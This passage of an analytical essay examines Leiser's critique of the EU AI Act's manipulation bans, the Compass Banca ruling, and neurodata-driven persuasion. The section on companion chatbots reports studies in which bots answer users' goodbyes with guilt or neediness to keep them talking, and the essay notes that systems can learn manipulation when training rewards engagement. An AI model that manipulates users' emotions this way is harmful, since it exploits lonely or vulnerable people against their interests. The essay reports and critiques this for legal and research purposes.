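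The Commission also says the ban can apply to manipulation that nobody intended. An AI system may learn manipulative tactics from its training data, or because human reviewers give it better ratings during training when it uses them. The provider has a defence if the behaviour is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

Leiser complains that the final text fails to define "psychological harm", but the final text does not use that term, as Leiser acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, a summary of the paper, repeats the confusion by presenting the 2021 wording as the version that legislators agreed. A similar complaint still applies, because the Act does not define "significant harm" either.

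The European Commission says that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that its severity, duration and scale all matter, as does the vulnerability of the people affected. But this doesn't establish how much harm is enough. Suppose the airline's software tricks a million passengers into buying €20 of insurance each. The total is large, and scale matters, but the Commission also says that the effects on individuals must always be significant, and a €20 loss probably isn't. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover this case, even though it best illustrates Leiser's worry about hidden architecture.

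Causation also remains difficult to prove. The Commission asks only for a plausible link, and harm need not have happened yet, but a regulator must still connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. Providers are not responsible for outside factors that they could not reasonably foresee, such as depression with causes in a user's personal life. In a case about a companion chatbot, the two sides would argue about whether such factors caused the harm and whether the provider could have foreseen them. The Commission says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion, but not which side this should favour.

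Leiser also worries about influence so gradual that it never produces an obvious injury. The Commission partly answers this by accepting that psychological harm can accumulate and that its timing is not decisive. But the ban also requires that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided, which poses a deeper difficulty. If a feed has changed someone's tastes over a year, a purchase may be exactly what that person now wants. A regulator would have to compare it with what the person would have wanted without the feed, which nobody can observe.

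The line between manipulation and persuasion also remains unclear. The Commission describes material distortion as going beyond lawful persuasion, and lawful persuasion as influence that respects autonomy, but these descriptions don't settle the hard cases. One of its useful examples is software that secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them higher prices at a weak moment. This is manipulative, but lawful under Article 5 unless it is likely to cause significant harm. When manipulation is tailored to one person, authorities may consider its effect on that person, not just on an average member of the targeted group.

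Leiser may have influenced some of this. The Commission's example of "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters users' perception of time and causes impatience and dependence, closely resembles an entry in one of Leiser's tables. The similarity suggests that the drafters had read the paper, or at least shared a source with it.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The Commission also thinks that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaching them carries the Act's highest fines. This is a reason not to rely on broad interpretation to fill the gaps in them.

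### Leiser's alternative wording

Leiser nevertheless proposes a generous interpretation. The paper sets out new wording for (a) and (b) and asks courts to find a way to read the Act accordingly. Some of the changes would widen the ban and others would narrow it.

| Element | Published Act | Leiser's wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, (a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Influence "at a subconscious level" | Narrower |
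| Decision, (a) | Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision | No such test | Wider |
| System, (b) | Exploits vulnerabilities | "Purposefully designed" to exploit them | Narrower |
| Vulnerability, (b) | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Age, physical or mental capacity, or other distinct attributes, including suggestibility and cognitive biases | Wider |
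| Kind of harm, both | Any kind | Physical or psychological | Narrower |
| Degree of harm, both | Significant | No threshold | Wider |
| Likelihood, both | Actual or reasonably likely | Likely or potential | Wider |

Leiser is in effect proposing an amendment, because courts could not adopt most of what he suggests through interpretation. They can read "manipulative" broadly, but they cannot delete the informed-decision test or the word "significant".

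The proposed wording would not be a clear improvement, because it restores "psychological harm", a term Leiser criticised for having no agreed definition, and extends it to harm that is merely possible. Even a frightening video game or a sad film recommendation could upset people. It is harder to understand why a proposal about deceptive design would drop financial harm, since much deceptive design is meant to take people's money.

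Leiser recommends separate definitions of deception, which would include an AI system misrepresenting its functions or performance, and purposeful manipulation, which would mean deliberate design choices intended to alter behaviour covertly. Both would be useful additions to the published Act, but they do not make up for the loss of the deception limb in Leiser's version of (a), which contains neither term. The definition of manipulation would also bring back the requirement of intent. Leiser asks for a definition of "personality traits" too, a phrase from Parliament's draft that the published Article 5(1)(b) does not use.

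Leiser also wants the Act to cover systems designed to change people's preferences over time in ways that could lead to harm. This would address the year-long feed more directly than the current text does, because a regulator could examine the change in preferences without first having to establish that a decision was distorted. But teachers and public health campaigns also try to change what people want. Leiser relies on harm and covertness to distinguish them from manipulative systems, so his proposal would face the same difficulties with both terms.

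Leiser proposes defining an "informed decision" as one made with complete understanding of all relevant information, outcomes and alternatives, and without distortion by AI. Hardly anyone meets that standard even when buying a phone. The European Commission asks for knowledge of the relevant information, including the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on behaviour. This standard is more workable. Leiser considers in his later books whether either standard assumes an unrealistically rational user.

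### A chatbot that answers goodbye with guilt

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, are a good test of both wordings. In 2026, Ruchika Joshi, Adinawa Adjagbodjou and Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, identified 37 dark patterns that can occur in AI chatbots. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, one companion app asked users who tried to leave to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The researchers advise companies to make sure their chatbots don't, by default, respond to goodbyes with simulated distress or guilt.

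De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion apps respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, they coded 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye as manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so companies can evidently avoid this. The researchers counted mild replies as manipulative, such as remarking that the user was leaving early. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

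The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 adults, who each chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds when the bot replied with a neutral goodbye, 42 seconds when it replied "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", and 98 seconds when it hinted that it had one more thing to say.

Guilt did not explain the effect in any condition. Participants who got angry tended to write more, and De Freitas and colleagues found that many others replied, apparently out of politeness, while still trying to leave. The participants had only just started using the bot, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has talked to a companion every night for months.

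Suppose an app sends this plea every night to a lonely adult, who stays up late talking to it and gradually withdraws from friends. The published Article 5(1)(a) can apply even though the user can read the plea. The plea is plausibly a manipulative technique, and perhaps a deceptive one, since the claim to need the user is false. A regulator would still have to show that the pleas seriously impaired the user's ability to decide when to stop talking.

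An extra 26 seconds would fall far short of significant harm, though months of dependency might amount to it. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It also says the ban does not cover a companion designed to be humanlike and engaging if it does not otherwise manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm, such as unhealthy attachment. The regulator would need evidence about the app's long-term users, which a one-off experiment cannot provide.

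Article 5(1)(b) would not help this user, because the Commission does not regard loneliness as a specific social or economic situation. A child would be in a stronger position, because age is a protected vulnerability, the provision has no informed-decision test, and the Commission specifically mentions humanlike systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children.

Under Leiser's version of (a), the harm would be easier to prove, since potential psychological harm is enough. But the regulator would first have to show that a plea the user consciously read had worked at a subconscious level, and the company would reply that the plea was not hidden.

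Leiser's version of (b) would cover the lonely adult more easily, because loneliness could count as a distinct attribute or psychological characteristic. The regulator would have a good case if the company had written the plea into the chatbot's instructions. But if the chatbot had learned to plead because training rewarded longer conversations, the company could say that it had never purposefully designed the system to exploit anyone. The published Act does not require purposeful design. If the plea persuaded the user to spend their savings on a premium subscription, the loss would count under the published Act but not by itself under Leiser's wording.

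Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, including points (a) and (b), according to the opening post of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

The regulator responsible for the chatbot case would depend on who built the underlying model. The European Union's July 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority would normally still supervise an app that runs on another company's model. If the chatbot is part of a very large platform, the Commission is to start with the platform's risk assessments under the Digital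 Services Act, as it did with TikTok.

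## Manipulation without a rational user: the books of 2025 and 2026

Leiser thinks much of EU law relies on a model of protection that fails because people don't decide in the way it assumes, and his two latest books build on that claim. The model is to inform people and leave them free to refuse. A cookie banner explains what a website wants to collect, and the visitor clicks yes or no. An airline displays the price of its insurance, and the passenger can untick the box. People who had the information and could have refused are considered to have made their own choice, and the law has little more to do.

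Leiser had already made this claim against the leading theories of internet regulation in *Rationality's role in the online environment*, a research poster from the Leiden years. Lessig pictured the person subject to his four forces as a "pathetic dot". Andrew Murray, Leiser's co-author in 2016, connected the dots in a network, and Emily Laidlaw concentrated on online gatekeepers. Leiser objects that all three assume people behave rationally. Real users rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, when they enter contracts or share personal data, and they lack many of the cues they would have face to face. Leiser thinks deceivers have noticed this but regulators have not. Leiser wants regulators to examine the type of decision and its setting, and to compensate where people are prone to err.

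The criticism weakens Lessig's argument less than Leiser suggests, because code constrains people whether or not they are rational, as a locked door does. It is stronger against rules that depend on people reading something. The psychology Leiser draws on is also more mixed than the word "irrational" implies. One school catalogues the errors that mental shortcuts cause, while another, known as "fast and frugal", stresses how well they often work. A passenger who always takes the cheapest fare and skips the small print usually does fine, unless a company designs its booking page to make that sensible habit expensive.

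### Personalised exploitation

Leiser extends the argument to system architecture in *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design, and the Law* (2025). The middle part, "Manipulation Beneath the Interface", has chapters on the personalisation of exploitation, AI-powered design and who is truly vulnerable.

The basic tool of personalised exploitation is a persuasion profile like those in Kaptein's snacking experiment. Leiser suggested in 2024 that a system could find a user especially sensitive to time pressure and show them one countdown after another. Leiser thinks companies could similarly exploit dyslexia with intricately worded offers.

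On the airline's site, one passenger might see that only three seats are left at this price, while another reads that most travellers buy the insurance. Neither belongs to a group that the law treats as vulnerable. The UCPD gives extra protection to groups vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has its own short list. But if software can find a weak moment in anybody, vulnerability depends on the circumstances as much as on the person, and even an experienced lawyer may be an easy target while booking a flight at midnight to get to a funeral.

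This is a good argument about where harm can occur, but it gives regulators little help in choosing cases. A child who cannot tell an advertisement from a game needs a kind of protection that the lawyer does not. As Leiser and Santos acknowledged, there is also little evidence that such tailoring is widespread.

### From brain recordings to ordinary signals

In *Artificial Intelligence, NeuroData, and Society* (2026), which booksellers listed for release in August, Leiser moves on to software that infers mental states. Leiser calls it NeuroAI. The term covers AI trained on neurodata, meaning data recorded from the brain or nervous system, and AI that uses ordinary signals calibrated against such data. *The Machine That Predicts Your Next Thought*, Leiser's notes on the first chapter, explains how this could affect people who have never worn a brain sensor. In outline, the process has four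 steps:

1. Researchers record volunteers' brain activity, for example with an EEG headset, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp.
2. They train a model to recognise the patterns that accompany a mental state such as fatigue or overload.
3. They also record eye movements, reaction times, heart rate or cursor hesitation, and the model learns which of these signals go with the brain patterns.
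4. A company runs the model on the ordinary signals alone.

"The brain provides the calibration. The body supplies the scale," Leiser writes. In principle, an airline could then infer from a passenger's cursor movements that they were too tired to compare prices.

A law that protects only brain recordings would cover the volunteers but not the passenger. In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) make the same objection and propose a wider legal category, "cognitive biometrics", for any bodily or behavioural data that can reveal mental states. They cite research that used EEG, eye-tracking and heart-rate data to predict personality traits, drug use and sexual orientation. They also reviewed the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain interfaces, virtual and augmented reality headsets and fitness wearables. Nine said they shared de-identified or aggregate data with third parties,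 and Samsung and Whoop indicated that they might use biometric data for marketing. The policies show what the companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they do. California's 2024 law on neural data has the same gap, because it excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data.

The value of the brain recordings is less clear. The airline already knows which passengers bought insurance, so it can train a model directly on cursor movements and sales. Recordings would help only if they identified susceptible passengers better than the sales records do. They may also transfer poorly to ordinary use, because a pause that signals overload in a laboratory may mean at home that the passenger was interrupted. Leiser distinguishes NeuroAI from older profiling because it models the conditions that precede behaviour. But a model trained only on cursor movements and sales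 might exploit the same hesitation without anyone having labelled it, and a law aimed at models developed using brain data would not cover it.

### Malik in the electronics store

Leiser illustrates the danger with Malik, an imaginary shopper who stands undecided and overwhelmed in an electronics store. He wears a lightweight augmented-reality headset that tracks his gaze, gestures, movement and neural signals. The system detects that he is overloaded and open to influence. The lighting softens, the sound changes and a personalised offer appears. Malik feels relieved, and the product feels right. Nobody has lied to him or told him to buy it, and he can still walk out.

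For Leiser, this is manipulation because the system acts while Malik's hesitation is still forming, before he can recognise the influence and resist it. Shops have long chosen music and lighting to encourage sales, and a good salesperson notices a wavering customer. But Malik can see the salesperson watching and discount the friendliness, whereas he cannot see what the headset has inferred or that the room has changed because of it.

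Leiser accepts that the same system could be helpful, but argues that the distinction between assistance and control begins to collapse. The distinction need not collapse completely.

Suppose the headset detected the same overload and reduced the display to the three models within Malik's budget, or suggested that he come back tomorrow. The sensor and the inference would be the same, but the aim would differ, and an investigator could look for that aim in what the company trained the system to maximise. The investigator could also ask whether Malik would object if he learned exactly what had happened. Neither test is perfect, because a shop may want both a sale and a satisfied customer. But both work better than asking only whether the adjustment came before conscious reflection, since helpful adjustments can do that too.

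### What brain decoders can do

Leiser's factual claims vary in strength. In *Announcing Artificial Intelligence, NeuroData, and Society*, Leiser writes that machine learning lets AI decode mental states before they become conscious, reconstruct inner speech and predict behaviour before a person decides. Leiser is more careful in the chapter notes, denying that machines have "mystical access to the mind".

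Brain interfaces have moved from spelling out words to producing conversational text and natural-sounding speech, according to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026). But unlike shoppers, users of the leading speech systems have surgically implanted electrodes that read their brain signals, and they cooperate in training the systems. These users are typically people who have lost the ability to speak.

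The results are more modest without surgery. Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* describes research that used fMRI scanners to infer words people were imagining and to reconstruct images from brain activity. Such a scanner fills a room, and the person inside has to lie still. EEG headsets are portable, but models that use them can identify emotions only to a limited extent. Elizalde Carranza adds that many decoding studies have small samples or have not been replicated, and that current systems do not give unrestricted access to thoughts.

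Some evidence supports the claim about states that are not yet conscious, but it too comes from implants. Some volunteers have an extra implant in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in reasoning, attention and planning. *Next Wild West*, a blog post that quotes a news feature, reports that such devices can pick up preconscious thought. But detecting a signal shortly before someone becomes aware of it is far from predicting what that person will buy.

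Malik's headset only has to detect overload, which his eye movements or heart rate might reveal without any neural signal. This makes the example more plausible than the general claims about decoding thought. But the example simply assumes that softer lighting at the right moment would sell more electronics.

Leiser replies to doubts about accuracy that an imperfect prediction can still have power, as long as institutions trust it and act on it. This argument is convincing for employers and the police. A fatigue monitor that is often wrong can still make a driver lose shifts, and an unreliable neural lie detector can still turn a witness into a suspect. The argument is less convincing for Malik, because a system that misreads him makes its offer at the wrong moment and he leaves. Bad predictions harm people mainly through unfair treatment, but this kind of manipulation works only if the prediction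 is at least partly right. A system slightly better than chance could still be profitable across a million shoppers, but its effect on each of them would be small.

### Compass Banca and the average consumer

The AI Act would probably not help Malik. The Commission's guidelines treat subliminal techniques as inherently covert, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so lighting timed to a brain signal might qualify. But an overpriced pair of headphones is not significant harm, and Article 5's separate ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, not shops. The UCPD does not require significant harm, but its usefulness depends largely on how rational the average consumer is presumed to be.

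The EU Court of Justice considered that question in November 2024. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered personal loans alongside insurance for risks unrelated to the loan, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority found that customers widely believed the two had to be bought together. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. When the bank refused, the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect "bounded rationality", the idea that people decide with limited attention, time and knowledge.

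Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the Court kept its definition but emphasised the word "reasonably". A consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect can still have cognitive biases. To find a practice unfair, an authority must establish that it would materially distort such a consumer's behaviour in the specific circumstances; the risk of a bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high, and note that the Court did not take up the idea that vulnerability is a universal condition.

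EU consumer law therefore does not assume a perfectly rational user, and Leiser's criticism is too broad if it implies otherwise. Brenncke (2023) had already argued in *Regulating Dark Patterns* that the EU's rules on dark patterns protect biased consumers. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, is closer to Leiser and argues that flawed assumptions about rationality and free will have made the EU's ban on manipulative AI too narrow. The judgment supports Brenncke on the principle but may still leave someone like Malik without a remedy.

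The Court held that presenting the loan and insurance together was not aggressive in itself, because framing does not necessarily involve pressure. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, points out that the practice might still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they could not have one without the other. Soft lighting hardly puts more pressure on a customer than a stack of contracts does, and nobody gave Malik a false impression, so the remaining option is the UCPD's general clause on professional diligence.

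Under that clause, an authority would have to show an effect on the average consumer, although the headset's timing was tailored to Malik alone. The Court did consider context, including loan applicants' need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time to decide. An authority might therefore ask how a reasonable shopper would react when overloaded and wearing a device that signals this to the seller. It might have better evidence than the Italian authority had, because a company developing such a system would probably compare sales with and without the adjustment. But higher sales would not be enough, since good advice also increases sales.

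The ruling is more helpful on remedies. Once an authority has found a trader's practice unfair, it may impose a cooling-off period if no equally effective and less restrictive measure exists, but it cannot impose one on all traders in advance. A delay fits Leiser's view of how people decide, because it gives a hurried or biased customer time to reconsider without adding more to read.

Leiser's 2024 definition of an informed decision fits that view badly, because it requires complete understanding and so assumes something close to the rational dot that Leiser rejects. The definition could also weaken Article 5(1)(a), since a company accused of impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision could reply that nobody has that ability.

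*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a more realistic definition of an informed decision, which requires comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. This definition is partly circular, because the Act identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions. A test closer to Leiser's view of psychology would depend on what a person with ordinary habits and limited attention would have chosen without the technique.

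### Old rights or new ones

Some scholars think that protecting people from this technology requires new human rights, called "neurorights". Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four: mental privacy, mental integrity, cognitive liberty and psychological continuity. The Neurorights Foundation, an American campaign group, examined seven human rights treaties and concluded that they did not protect brain data well enough, according to JMIR, a digital health journal. In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and data derived from it, in its constitution. Magee and colleagues say this change forced the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's EEG data in 2023.

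Leiser would rather adapt the existing rights to freedom of thought, privacy and mental integrity. Elizalde Carranza also thinks new rights may be unnecessary, because the AI Act already applies to AI that assists neurotechnology. But this argument relies partly on Article 5, which Leiser considers too vague. Elizalde Carranza also notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website.

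Adapting old rights avoids the long process of amending treaties, and it suits ordinary signals better. A right to privacy can cover Malik's gaze as well as his brain signals, while a right over brain activity might cover only the brain signals. But this approach leaves judges with difficult decisions. Freedom of thought is absolute, so a state cannot justify interfering with it by pointing to a competing interest. Courts would probably be reluctant to apply it to a shop that detects hesitation, because the same reasoning might threaten ordinary advertising. Chile's experience suggests that explicit wording helps, although in Europe the senator might have obtained the same result through the GDPR's right to erasure.

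The two camps agree more on what the law should cover than on whether it needs new rights. Ienca and Nita Farahany, who advocates a right to cognitive liberty, co-wrote the proposal on cognitive biometrics. It would protect heart rate and eye movement data that reveal mental states, the ordinary signals that worry Leiser.
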